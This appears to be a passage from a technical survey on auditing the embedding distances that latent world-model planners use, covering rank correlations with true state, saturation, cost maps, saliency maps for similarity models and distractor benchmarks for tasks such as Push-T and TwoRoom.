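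The proposition shows what is possible, but a given encoder may behave differently. Metric leverage also depends on which scenes the auditor samples. Lighting direction contributes nothing to the distance if the goal photo and the live scene have the same lighting. It also has little effect on the planner's choice if every candidate plan ends in the same lighting. An auditor should therefore compute leverage twice, once over the scenes the robot will meet and once over the predicted outcomes of a single batch of candidate plans.

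### Correlating the distance with the true state

A more direct test compares embedding distances with true differences between scenes. The auditor computes the squared embedding distance and the squared difference in the task's state variables for many pairs of images, then measures how well the two rankings of the pairs agree, usually with Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when the rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

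Suppose the mug is 2, 5, 10 and 30 cm from its place in four images, and the goal distances are 10, 25, 40 and 30. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 3, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Squaring the distances doesn't affect this result because their order stays the same, but changing which state variables are on the list or how much weight each one gets can change it.

Hu and colleagues ran this test on five simulated tasks, with 1.12 million pairs per task. They also trained linear probes on the same embeddings, after reducing DINO-WM's to 1,499 numbers, and averaged planning success over five search budgets.

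| Task | Probe R², LeWorldModel / DINO-WM | Rank correlation | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.13 / 0.70 | 64% / 52% |
| Reacher | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 79% / 73% |
| Cube | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.00 / 0.46 | 64% / 63% |
| TwoRoom | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.85 | 83% / 98% |
| PointMaze | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 81% / 90% |

The two models have similar probe scores on all five tasks, but their rank correlations differ widely on four of them. On Push-T, LeWorldModel has the better probe score, while DINO-WM has a much better rank correlation. So a probe score can't replace a test of the distance.

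The correlation doesn't predict planning success well either, at least between different models. DINO-WM has a higher correlation than LeWorldModel on Push-T and Reacher but succeeds less often. One likely reason is that its world model is less accurate, so the planner applies the distance to worse predictions. On Push-T, the squared error in its predictions, relative to the typical squared distance between outcomes, was 0.28, compared with 0.035 for LeWorldModel.

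Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the planner's choice can be than the best candidate. The bound has one term that grows as the correlation falls and another that grows with prediction error. It is too loose to set a pass mark. With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, the first term alone allows the chosen outcome to be about 11 standard deviations worse than the best one.

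LeWorldModel succeeds 64% of the time on Cube despite a correlation of zero. The benchmark may partly explain this. When Bhosikar and colleagues sampled Cube episodes with goals the same 25 steps ahead, the block started within tolerance of its goal in 183 of 250. An auditor should remove such cases before interpreting a success rate.

### Saturation as a second explanation

LeWorldModel's figure of 0.13 on Push-T looks like a case of low leverage. Hu and colleagues write that state information can be easy to decode while "barely influencing" the distance. Bhosikar and colleagues dispute this explanation for Push-T and attribute the low figure to the saturation they had measured. They repeated the correlation test on 6.3 million pairs, got a similar overall figure, and then split the pairs by how much the scenes actually differed.

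| Pairs of scenes | Median block separation | Median embedding distance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| closest 0.1% | 4 pixels | 8.0 | 0.57 |
| closest 5% | 14 pixels | 18.5 | 0.41 |
| the other 95% | 53 pixels | 19.7 | 0.11 |
| all | 51 pixels | 19.7 | 0.16 |

Most random pairs are so far apart that their embedding distance has reached its ceiling, where it barely tracks separation. These pairs dominate the overall correlation. When Bhosikar and colleagues looked only at pairs with similar block angles, the correlation was 0.47 up to a separation of about 16 pixels and 0.02 beyond that.

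This is good evidence for saturation. Restricting a sample to a narrow range normally lowers a correlation because the values vary less, but here the correlation is higher among the close pairs. If the block's position had too little effect on the distance, the correlation would be low among those pairs too.

The low overall figure still matters despite this reply, because a planner that starts 50 pixels from its goal has to find its way through the range where the correlation is 0.11. Even among the closest 5% of pairs, the correlation is a moderate 0.41, and the median separation of 14 pixels is well above the 8.8 pixels within which the block's position counts as a success. Hu and colleagues are right that the distance is a poor guide across the whole task, but the block does have a large effect on the distance, as Bhosikar and colleagues say.

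The two faults also need different repairs. If leverage is low, the distance should weight the position more heavily everywhere. If the distance saturates, the position already has plenty of weight near the goal, and the planner needs a closer intermediate goal photo or a different measure for long distances. The auditor can't distinguish the two faults from an overall correlation, so the report should give the correlation separately for several ranges of true distance.

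### Training the distances or training the readout

If a low correlation harms planning, training the encoder to raise it should help. SCALE does this for LeWorldModel without changing the planner. At each training step, it samples 4,096 pairs of frames, half from within the same short clip and half from different episodes, and adds a penalty of 1 minus the correlation between their squared embedding distances and squared state differences.

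Any benefit from shaping the distances could come merely from showing the encoder the true state during training, so Hu and colleagues trained a control, Aux, on the same state variables. Aux trains a small network to read the state out of the embedding, which also trains the encoder to make the state readable, but it does not shape the distances.

| Task | Rank correlation, LeWorldModel / Aux / SCALE | Planning success |
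|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 / 0.18 / 0.77 | 63.9% / 69.1% / 68.3% |
| Reacher | 0.18 / 0.17 / 0.53 | 78.8% / 80.0% / 81.4% |
| Cube | 0.00 / 0.03 / 0.56 | 64.3% / 68.4% / 70.8% |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.77 | 82.5% / 83.3% / 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 / 0.52 / 0.80 | 80.9% / 78.7% / 83.4% |

Aux made the state easier to read but barely changed the correlations. SCALE raised success in all ten combinations of five tasks and two search methods. Aux raised it in seven, left it unchanged in one, and lowered it in two.

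TwoRoom gives the clearest support for the argument. All three models have probe scores of at least 0.995 on it, so readability hardly differs, and only the model with better distances plans much better. But on Push-T, Aux did slightly better than SCALE despite a correlation of 0.18 against 0.77, perhaps because SCALE improves the order of distant scenes while success depends on the last few pixels. Most of the other gaps between Aux and SCALE are 1 to 5 percentage points, from two training runs per method. The experiment shows that making the state readable isn't enough for consistent gains, but it doesn't show that a higher correlation always brings them.

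### Singh's test in two rooms

Singh examined a more severe failure, using a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, where an agent has to move between two rooms through a doorway. The agent reached 94% of goals 25 steps away, but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

Prediction errors grow with every step, so Singh checked whether the world model was the problem. He rolled it forward along recorded actions and divided its error by the error of assuming nothing moves. The ratio was 0.09 after 25 steps, the furthest the planner looks ahead, and still only 0.19 after 75. The encoder also captured the necessary information. A ridge probe fitted on 350 rendered positions and tested on 150 others recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.992 and an average error of 1.7 units.

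The distance did much worse, with a Pearson correlation of 0.43 between embedding distance and true distance. The averages by range show where it fails.

| True distance (units) | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The image distance is nearly flat when the agent is more than about 80 units from its goal and falls beyond about 120, so an agent far from its goal can lower the image distance by moving further away. The drop is under 4%, but the planner picks the candidate with the lowest image distance, however small the difference. Consistent with this, 26 of the 37 unsuccessful runs ended further from the goal than they began. Success was 100% for goals under 60 units away, 37% between 60 and 100, and 6% between 100 and 140.

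Singh then changed only how the planner scores predicted outcomes, keeping the encoder, world model and search the same. The first replacement decodes both positions with the probe and measures the distance between them. The second, which needs no position labels, is a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two frames of a recording. Singh ran both on the reproduction and on the original authors' released weights, with 50 episodes per result and goals 100 steps away.

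| Weights | Usual distance | Distance between decoded positions | Learned step estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| reproduction | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| original release | 14% | 70% | 34% |

In the reproduction, the learned estimate did best because it accounts for the wall. For pairs of positions equally far apart in a straight line, it gave values 24% higher when the wall was between them, while the usual squared distance gave values 4% lower. An auditor running a correlation test should therefore use the length of the route as the "true difference" wherever a straight line isn't possible.

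On the original weights, the learned estimate did clearly worse than the simpler one. Singh attributes this to training the network on embeddings of real frames, while the planner applies it to predicted embeddings. With this world model, its error was 74% higher on predicted embeddings. Including them in its training cut the increase to 11%, and this is the version that reached 34%. A linear probe may have held up better because it has no hidden layers that can respond erratically to unfamiliar inputs. An auditor should test any probe on predicted embeddings too, by running the recorded actions in the simulator and comparing the decoded position with the true one.

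Swapping the planner's scoring function is a strong test because it intervenes on the scoring alone. If the planner recovers, the original distance was at fault. But the study covers one simple environment with one training run per set of weights, and it doesn't explain why the distance saturates. Singh also compared four sets of weights and found that long-range success rose with rank correlation across all four, from 14% at 0.42 to 80% at 0.87. Four sets would line up this way by chance one time in 24, and the two better sets also used different training settings. Singh adds that success fell as one-step prediction became more accurate, but the three published errors of 0.12, 0.41 and 0.83 go with success rates of 26%, 14% and 80%, which don't follow that pattern.

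### When the other directions hold the same factor

In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result on TwoRoom with three training runs of LeWorldModel. They are a different team from the one behind DiTaR. They also looked at which part of the embedding was responsible. A linear probe for two coordinates uses only two directions of the embedding, so they split the difference between a predicted outcome and the goal into the part along those directions and the remainder.

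In this real case, the two position directions supplied 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared goal distance across candidate plans, close to the 1% in the mug example. Planning succeeded in 1.7% of episodes with the full distance, 1.7% with the remainder alone, and 90.8% with only the two position directions. A larger search, with 1,000 candidates and twice as many rounds, raised success with the full distance to only 2.5%.

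In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out that the image in TwoRoom depends only on the agent's position. The other 99% of the distance must therefore also reflect position, in a form that a linear probe doesn't use, rather than irrelevant features of the scene. They argue that the embeddings lie near a curved surface. On such a surface, two positions at opposite ends of a long route can be close together in straight-line distance.

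Metric leverage therefore describes a direction, not a scene factor. A low share for the probe's directions doesn't show that the lamp or the background dominates the distance. Kutluozen and colleagues give the same warning about a related score, reverse predictivity, which is the share of an embedding's variance that a linear formula can predict from the listed factors. It was 0.19 for the trained DINOv3 network and 0.02 for the untrained one, but a factor encoded along a curve would also get a low score. To find out whether the lamp matters, the auditor has to dim it and measure how much the distance changes.

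You et al. tested the idea of a curved surface by replacing the usual distance with a path length. They linked each embedding from the recordings to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path through these links. For goals 75 steps away in TwoRoom, success rose from 27% to 95%. They also replaced the world model with the simulator, so that every prediction was exact. On 100 of the same pairs, the success rate was then 19% with the usual distance and 100% with the path length, which rules out prediction error as the cause of the failures with the usual distance.

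These repairs work less well when an agent has to push or grip objects, because a poor distance is then only one of several faults. On Push-T with goals 100 steps away, the path length raised success only from 13% to 28%, and exact predictions brought it to 36%. Li and colleagues combined the usual distance with a cost function trained on the true state, which raised Push-T success from 40% to 53% for goals 50 steps away.

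### Cost maps

A map of goal distances shows where in the scene the distance is unreliable, while a correlation or an average by range shows only that it is unreliable. To make the map, the auditor fixes a goal image, renders the object at every permitted position on a grid, and colours each cell by its goal distance. For the mug, a 2 cm grid over a shelf 60 cm long and 20 cm deep takes 300 renders.

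A map of the true distance, measured along the shortest route, should appear beside the cost map. A good cost map has a single low region, or basin, around the goal, and rises along every route leading away from it. You et al. drew such maps for TwoRoom and found other basins far from the goal. In every failed episode, the agent got stuck in one region for the rest of the run. For one pair of start and goal, the rank correlation between cost and route length was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole map. On all four tasks they tested, the cost rose with true distance only over a short range and then levelled off.

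Two general-purpose encoders, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, have the same problem as LeWorldModel. Mylonas and Spyropoulos mapped the goal distance for both in a pair of rooms and a U-shaped maze, and neither encoder's distance reliably ranked positions by the length of the route to the goal. Which encoder did better depended on the goal, so a map for one goal isn't enough to choose between them.

They also turned the maps into scores to compare many goals. Across 16 combinations of goal and room layout, they counted how often I-JEPA's distance was lower for whichever of two positions had the shorter route. It was right for 71.9% of all pairs, but for only 48.5% of pairs in the room opposite the goal, which is no better than guessing. Near the doorway, 39.2% of the steps that shortened the route raised the distance. A small network that adjusts the embeddings before the comparison increased accuracy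 to 85.8% for all pairs and 77.1% in the opposite room, and reduced the share of doorway steps with the error to 15.6%. In the original layout, the network raised planning success from 54% to 98% across 50 cases.

An auditor can search a map for traps automatically by listing every cell, other than the goal, that has no neighbour with a lower value. Suppose a row of cells has the values 0, 6, 11, 14, 9 and 13, with the goal at the left. The fifth cell, with a value of 9, is a trap because both its neighbours are higher. To escape, the planner has to plan at least three cells ahead, where the value drops to 6. A trap may be harmless if it is narrower than the distance the arm can move the mug within one plan, so the auditor should compare each trap's width with that distance.

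A map shows only two variables at a time. For the mug, separate maps with it upright and tipped over would show whether a tipped mug in the right place scores better than an upright one slightly out of place. The auditor can also draw the map at full and low lamp brightness and subtract one from the other. A uniform difference doesn't change which position the planner prefers, but if the difference varies across the shelf, dim light may create a trap that the first map didn't have. Mylonas and Spyropoulos give each of their maps its own colour scale, which works for comparing shapes, but maps that will be subtracted need a common scale.

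## Mapping which parts of an image produce the distance

A saliency map colours each region of an image by how much it contributes to a model's output, here the goal distance. It needs only the two images that the planner compares, while a cost map, which shows how the distance varies as an object moves around the scene, takes hundreds of renders. If the distance stays high with the mug in place, the saliency map may show that the excess comes from a bowl or the arm's pose.

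### Why a distance needs a different kind of map

Researchers developed most saliency methods for classifiers, which take one image and return a score for a label such as "mug". The saliency map marks the pixels that raise that score. A distance takes two images, so the effect of a region in one depends on what the other shows. A bowl on the shelf adds to the distance if the goal photo shows a bare shelf, but adds almost nothing if the goal photo shows the same bowl in the same place.

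Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, explain this with a linear encoder, which multiplies an image x by a matrix W. The similarity of two images, measured as a dot product, is then

⟨Wx, Wx′⟩ = Σ ⟨W_i, W_j⟩ · x_i · x′_j,

where W_i is the i-th column of W and the sum runs over all pairs of i and j. Every term multiplies one feature of the first image by one feature of the second. Suppose each image has only two features, mug and lamp, and ⟨W_i, W_j⟩ is 1 for matching features and 0.5 for different ones.

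| | Mug in goal photo (3) | Lamp in goal photo (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mug in live image (2) | 6 | 1 |
| Lamp in live image (1) | 1.5 | 1 |

The similarity is 9.5, and 2.5 of that comes from comparing the mug in one image with the lamp in the other. A map of the live image alone would give 7 for the mug and 2.5 for the lamp, without showing the mug-lamp comparisons separately.

For this reason, the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) concludes that single-feature methods don't suffice for similarity models. That conclusion is too strict for a planner, which keeps the goal photo fixed throughout a search. The distance then depends only on the live image, so a single-image method can divide it among that image's regions. The method can't show which part of the goal photo each region was compared with.

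### Covering regions

The simplest method needs no access to the network's internals. *Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from classifiers to image similarity. The steps for a goal distance are as follows.

1. Compute the distance between the live image and the goal photo.
2. Cover one region of the live image and compute the distance again.
3. Repeat with the cover in other places.
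4. Colour each region by the average change in distance over all the covers that included it.

The auditor could also cover regions in both images, but this can hide a region's effect on the distance. Plummer and colleagues give the example of two garments that count as similar if both have a special button or neither does. Covering one button lowers the similarity, but covering both leaves it high. The same would happen with a mug that is in place in both images. In tests with RISE, a method that covers random sets of regions, keeping one image fixed gave clearly better maps for fashion photos but made little difference for animal photos. Covering only the live image is therefore a sensible default.

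*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) adapts RISE to distances. The method makes 1,000 copies of an image, each with about half of it hidden at random, and ranks them by their cosine distance to a second image. It then compares what is visible in the closest 10% of copies with what is visible in the furthest 10%, so the resulting map shows both which parts reduce the distance and which increase it. For photos of a bee and a fly, the wings reduce the distance and the bee's stripes increase it. The method uses ranks because the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, too little to serve as weights.

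These maps depend on the settings. When Meijer and Bos compared a photo of a car with the caption "a bicycle", the map marked the wheels if the masks left 10% of the photo visible, but the car's body if they left 30% or more, perhaps because a wheel seen on its own could belong to a bicycle. An auditor should try several settings and several random seeds, and distrust anything that appears in only one map.

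Covering part of the image also changes the scene. A black square on the shelf is an object that the goal photo doesn't contain, and few encoders were trained on images of kitchens with black squares in them. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) measured how far covers push embeddings from those of ordinary images. For DINOv2, their score was 1.39 with a black cover and 1.06 with heavy blur, where lower is better.

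A more natural way to cover a region of the current image is to paste in the same region of the goal photo, provided the camera hasn't moved. The resulting drop in distance measures how much matching that region would help. The edges of the pasted piece may still affect the encoder, especially if the two images differ in lighting.

### Following gradients

Covering parts of the image takes hundreds of runs of the encoder. A gradient takes only one forward and one backward run, and it measures how much the output would change if each input number changed slightly. *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models* (Zheng, Karanam and colleagues, 2020) uses gradients with respect to feature maps, the grids of numbers inside a convolutional network that record where it detected each kind of pattern.

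1. Scale both embeddings, f₁ and f₂, to length 1. To explain why two images differ, give each dimension the weight w = |f₁ − f₂|. Values of 0.99 and 0.01 give a weight of 0.98, while 0.80 and 0.78 give 0.02. (To explain a similarity, use 1 − |f₁ − f₂| instead.)
2. Compute a score for each image, s = w · f.
3. Take the gradient of s with respect to each feature map and average it over all positions, which gives one weight per feature map.
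4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up, and set negative values to zero.

An auditor should leave out the last part of step 4, because that part deletes every region that lowers the score. The score also differs from the planner's distance, since scaling the embeddings to length 1 discards their lengths. It is better to take the gradient of the planner's distance instead.

For squared Euclidean distance, the gradient with respect to the live embedding z is 2(z − z_g), where z_g is the goal embedding. It is zero when the scene matches the photo, so the map is blank, even if a hand on the shelf would raise the distance sharply. The gradient is also small wherever the distance has saturated. It measures how slight changes to the current scene would affect the distance, which can differ greatly from how much what is already there contributes to it.

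Gradients are also noisy in deep networks, and Eberle and colleagues warn that they become less informative with every added layer. Roberts and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could recover the similarity score from each type of explanation. For Euclidean distance, the average R² over six encoders, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, was 0.63 for gradients and 0.82 for blurring parts of the image.

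### Integrated attributions and the reference input

Averaging gradients along a path avoids relying on the gradient at a single point. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) does this for text encoders that compare two inputs.

1. Choose a reference input r that carries as little information as possible. For text, they use a row of padding symbols.
2. Move from r to a in N equal steps. At each step, record how strongly every number in the embedding responds to every input feature. The average of these records is a matrix, J_a. Do the same for b to get J_b.
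3. For feature i of a and feature j of b, compute A_ij = (a − r)_i · (J_aᵀ J_b)_ij · (b − r)_j.

With enough steps, the entries of A add up to

f(a, b) − f(a, r) − f(r, b) + f(r, r),

where f is the similarity. The reference therefore sets the zero point: A explains how the similarity of a and b differs from what comparisons with r would give. If everything has zero similarity to r, the last three terms vanish and the matrix sums to the similarity score itself. Möller and colleagues ensure this by subtracting the reference's embedding from every other embedding. That changes the scores, so they had to fine-tune the encoders. Their best adjusted encoder was slightly less accurate than its unadjusted counterpart, with rank correlations of 85.9 and 87.6 with the benchmark's labels.

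Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, extended the method to images using CLIP, a pair of encoders that embed images and captions in the same space. They use a black image as the reference and leave the model unchanged, so the matrix sums only approximately to the score. The method also works on two images, giving one value for every pair of patches. Two grids of 196 patches would give 38,416 values, too many to display at once, so an auditor can select the mug in the goal photo, add up the values for its patches, and show the result over the live image.

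The number of steps needed depends on the layer. In Möller and colleagues' best text encoder, 50 steps were enough for a layer near the output, a middle layer needed 1,000, and the error for the earliest layers had not begun to settle after 2,500. Moeller and colleagues use the second-to-last hidden layer and 50 steps.

Squared Euclidean distance avoids the need for fine-tuning. Subtracting the reference's embedding, E(r), from both embeddings leaves the distance between them unchanged:

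‖z − z_g‖² = ‖z − E(r)‖² + ‖z_g − E(r)‖² − 2 (z − E(r)) · (z_g − E(r)).

Each term on the right is a dot product that the method can divide among pairs of features. The result is exact except for the error from using a finite number of steps.

If the auditor needs a map of only the live image, they can use integrated gradients, the single-image version, with the goal photo as the reference. The distance is zero at that reference, so the pixels' contributions add up to the whole distance. Any pixel that is identical in both images gets a contribution of zero. However, the images along the path from the goal photo to the live image are blends of the two scenes, which the encoder has probably never seen.

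### One term per patch

When a planner compares patch grids, its squared distance already splits exactly:

‖z − z_g‖² = Σ ‖z_p − z_g,p‖²,

where p runs over the patches. L1 distance splits in the same way. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) describes DINO-WM's cost as an average over patches and channels, which divides every term by the same constant and doesn't affect the shares.

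The planner computes these terms anyway, so the map takes almost no extra computation. It also works for predicted outcomes, which are embeddings with no image to cover. Rerunning the search for every covered region would take a lot of computation. In the DINO-WM setup of *Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients* (2026), with a 16 × 16 grid, each planning step takes about 14 million patch-level computations.

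LeWorldModel's single vector has no such split. The score can still be split by patch if an encoder averages its patch vectors into one and the planner scores by cosine similarity. *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019) shows that each patch's share of the similarity is the dot product of its vector with the other image's averaged vector, divided by a constant.

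Even an exact map is easy to misread. Suppose the scene matches the photo except that the lamp has dimmed and someone has put a hand on the shelf. For simplicity, assume the effects of these two changes on the distance add up.

| Change | Patches affected | Added to each | Added in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| dimmer light | 196 | 0.1 | 19.6 |
| hand | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The four patches with the hand each have a value of 3.1, and the other 192 each have 0.1. On the map, the hand stands out against a nearly uniform background, but the light contributes 62% of the distance. The auditor should therefore print totals beside the map. In this example, they are 12.4 for the four brightest patches and 19.2 for the rest.

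*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case of this in a detector of manufacturing defects that uses squared distances between pixels. The detector's maps were brightest at the defects, but a good part of the score came from fine detail spread over the background. Switching to a better method of resizing images, which smooths out such detail, raised the share of defects the detector missed from 4% to 26%. Performance fell even further with L1 distance, which gives more weight to small, widespread differences.

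According to You et al., planners stopped comparing pixels because large objects such as the robot arm dominated the distance. Adding up the terms for the patches that the arm covers shows whether it still dominates the distance between embeddings.

The auditor can subtract one candidate's patch terms from another's to find out what decides the planner's choice between them. Dim light that adds the same amount to both disappears from this difference map, while a hand that the arm hides in only one of them shows up clearly.

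### Output patches are not image regions

Patches exchange information inside the encoder through attention, so the term for one patch can reflect a change elsewhere in the image. Moeller and colleagues note that their own maps have the same limit because the hidden layers they use no longer correspond strictly to positions in the input.

Suppose the hand in the example also changes how the encoder represents the rest of the kitchen, adding 0.05 to each of the other 192 patches. This adds 9.6 in total, so the hand's true effect is 21.6, more than the light's. The map would show this 9.6 on the wall and the shelf, where it would look like part of the light's effect.

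To measure the spread, the auditor can photograph the scene with and without the hand, subtract the two patch maps, and add up the change outside the patches the hand covers. If this outside change is a large share of the total, the patch map is a poor guide to image regions. Covering regions or tracing gradients back to the pixels is then more suitable, since both start from the input.

### Checking whether a map is faithful

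The usual check is to delete the regions that the map marks, strongest first, and see whether the output changes accordingly. Plummer and colleagues remove 1% of the pixels at a time and plot the similarity after each step. They also do the reverse, starting from a blank image and restoring the marked pixels first. For a goal distance, the deletion test can replace marked regions of the live image with the same regions of the goal photo, which should make the distance fall quickly. The reverse test starts from the goal photo and pastes in the marked regions of the live image, which should make the distance rise quickly.

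The same test also needs a run that deletes parts in random order, because removing any part of an image changes the output. Moeller and colleagues deleted patches from images that were being compared with captions and reported the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. On OpenAI's CLIP, their method scored 16.3 and random deletion scored 20.5. Three of the four rival methods scored between 20.3 and 21.0, about the same as random, and the fourth scored 24.0, which is worse than random.

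A signed map marks some pixels as increasing the distance and others as reducing it, and each kind needs its own test. When Meijer and Bos deleted the pixels marked as setting the bee apart from the fly, the distance fell a lot. Deleting the pixels marked as bringing the images together had about as much effect as deleting random ones. They attribute this to the classifier's confidence that the photo showed a bee, but for that pair the test supports the map only for the pixels that increase the distance.

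A second check is to replace or shuffle the network's learned weights and draw the map again. If the map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned. Meijer and Bos shuffled the layers of a 16-layer network cumulatively, starting from the output. The correlation with the original map fell to 0.09 after the first layer and stayed between −0.27 and 0.28. They conclude that their maps depend strongly on the model. However, when they shuffled one layer and left the others intact, the correlation remained above 0.5 for eight of the 16 layers and reached 0.92 for one. Shuffling a single layer is therefore a weak test, and an auditor should randomise the whole network.

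When the map is of a goal distance, even an untrained encoder will probably mark the hand, because the live image and the goal photo often differ only there. Comparing the encoder's map with a plain map of pixel differences is therefore useful. If the two look the same, the encoder's map shows where the images differ but little about what the encoder responds to. Training should change the relative totals, such as how much the hand contributes compared with the light.

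### From a marked region to a test

Maps are most useful for finding factors that nobody thought to list. Kauffmann and colleagues mapped the similarity of fish photos for three encoders trained without class labels and found that all three responded to the people in the photos, not the fish. They then tested fish classifiers built on two of the encoders on an altered test set in which every photo contained people. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for one and from 83.1% to 75.6% for the other. In an audit, a map can likewise suggest a factor, and a single-change test can then provide evidence of whether it matters.

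A marked region also doesn't show which of its properties matters. Four bright patches at a hand could reflect the hand's colour, its shape, its shadow or the piece of shelf it hides. To separate such properties, Roberts and colleagues split embeddings into "concepts", recurring directions that a second network learns from many images. They remove one concept at a time and recompute the similarity. For two shirts, the leading concept was stripes, and another seemed to capture the contrast between garment and background. This approach might suit lighting, which isn't confined to one part of the image. But the concepts depend on the images used to find them, and for Euclidean distance the method recovered the score hardly better than multiplying the two images' concept values (R² of 0.87 against 0.85).

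People can also become overconfident when they see a map. Plummer and colleagues asked 59 people to guess which of two images a model had judged more similar to a third. On fashion photos, 66.0% of guesses were correct without an explanation and 56.7% with saliency maps, yet everyone who saw the maps called them helpful. On animal photos, the maps raised accuracy from 42.0% to 53.8%. Each question had only one to four answers per version of the study, so these figures are rough.

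A factor that doesn't show up on the map may still affect the distance, because the map, like metric leverage, depends on the scenes sampled. If the goal photo and the live image were both taken with the lamp at full brightness, the map won't show the lamp's effect, even if the encoder responds strongly to dimming. A blank area on the map therefore doesn't justify dropping a row from the audit table.

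## Testing planners with distractors and altered scenes

A distractor benchmark changes how a scene looks, keeps the task the same, and counts how often the planner still succeeds. In the kitchen, the arm might try to put the mug on the shelf 50 times in normal light and 50 times in dim light. If it succeeds 45 times in normal light and 20 times in dim light, the change has disrupted some part of the system. Displacement measurements can't show this because they leave out the world model and the search. But a success rate doesn't show which part failed or whether the goal distance contributed.

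### Controllable scene factors

The Distracting Control Suite (2021) and DMC-VB (2024) add visual distractors to simulated control tasks. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out that such benchmarks cover only certain families of environments and change only what the camera sees. Their platform of the same name can also change physical properties.

If a simulator's internals can be edited, the auditor can set factors by name, such as the agent's colour, the block's size or the floor's friction. Each factor keeps its value for a whole episode, so random flicker between frames can't explain a failure. If the simulator is closed, the platform can instead blur the rendered image, shift its colours, replace its background or cover patches of it. These edits can't affect the physics, whereas a larger block both looks and moves differently.

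The platform can create a task from a recording by starting the agent at one frame and using a later frame as the goal image. In the Push-T tests, the goal frame comes 25 steps after the starting frame, and the planner has 50 steps to reach it. The goal is reachable because the recorded agent got from one frame to the other. Its difficulty depends on who controlled that agent, which affects how to read the results below.

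### Two baselines for the same Push-T scores

In *stable-worldmodel-v1* (February 2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues tested their reproduction of DINO-WM on Push-T with 13 scene changes, each made on its own. The planner succeeded in 94% of attempts in the unaltered scene but in only 4% to 20% in the altered scenes, so almost any change seems to make it fail most of the time.

However, the 94% comes from expert recordings. According to the text of the February paper, success in the unaltered scene was only 12% when the starts and goals came from recordings of an agent acting at random. In May, Maes and colleagues published the same 13 scores for altered scenes in a table where, according to the caption, all tests used random-policy recordings. In that table, DINO-WM scored 20% in the unaltered scene. It scored 92% in a separate test on expert recordings in the May paper.

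The average of the 13 altered scores is 12.9%, and its meaning depends on the baseline.

| Unaltered score | Recordings behind it | Change to the altered average |
|---|---|---|
| 94% (February table) | expert | −81 points |
| 20% (May table) | random policy | −7 points |
| 12% (February text) | random policy | +1 point |

Only the random-policy baselines match the altered tests, and they show that DINO-WM does badly on these starts and goals whatever the scene looks like. The February table therefore mostly measures the switch from expert to random-policy recordings and gives little evidence about colours or sizes.

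The samples are also too small to rank the 13 changes. Every score on an altered scene is an even percentage, which is consistent with 50 attempts per change. With 50 attempts, scores of 12% and 20% could come from the same true success rate. Only the two scores of 4%, for the agent's size and the position of a green T on the floor, are so far below 20% that chance doesn't easily explain the difference, and even that is weak evidence among 13 comparisons. Random actions succeed about 2% to 4% of the time on Push-T, so a planner that starts at 20% can't fall much further.

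The May table also covers LeWorldModel and PLDM, a similar model that compresses each image into a single vector. Both score 50.8% on the unaltered scene and average 18.6% on altered ones, but the scene changes may not explain the whole drop. A score of 50.8% can't come from 50 attempts. It equals 130 successes out of 256, the number of recordings that Maes and colleagues used in a different analysis. LeWorldModel also scores only 14% when the agent in Push-T is turned, even though the agent is a plain disc and turning it should leave the picture unchanged. Unless that setting also alters something else, the altered and unaltered runs probably differed in more than the scene.

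An auditor can catch this by running the altered-scene test with the factor set to its normal value (a null alteration). The result should match the unaltered score. Both conditions should use the same starts, goals, random seeds and step limit.

Other tests in the May paper give better evidence that appearance affects LeWorldModel. When Maes and colleagues varied the background colour continuously, success stayed high for near-white and green backgrounds and collapsed for strong reds, blues and purples. They also covered parts of the picture with squares. A few squares had little effect on the models' success, but it fell quickly as the number grew.

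### Background changes with a matching baseline

Toso and colleagues compared each model with its own unaltered score. In their PointMaze task, a ball has to roll through a maze to a target. They tested DINO-WM, a version of DINO-WM that had trained with random backgrounds in 40% of its data, and their own model, which adds a bisimulation encoder (one that brings scenes together if they behave alike). They report relative losses, which convert to these success rates:

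| Scene | DINO-WM | With random training backgrounds | With bisimulation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| slight background change | 72% | 82% | 80% |
| colour gradient | 60% | 82% | 76% |
| large colour change | 56% | 68% | 86% |
| large colour gradient | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| moving coloured dots | 78% | 82% | 82% |
| mean relative loss | 21.5% | 7.8% | −3.1% |

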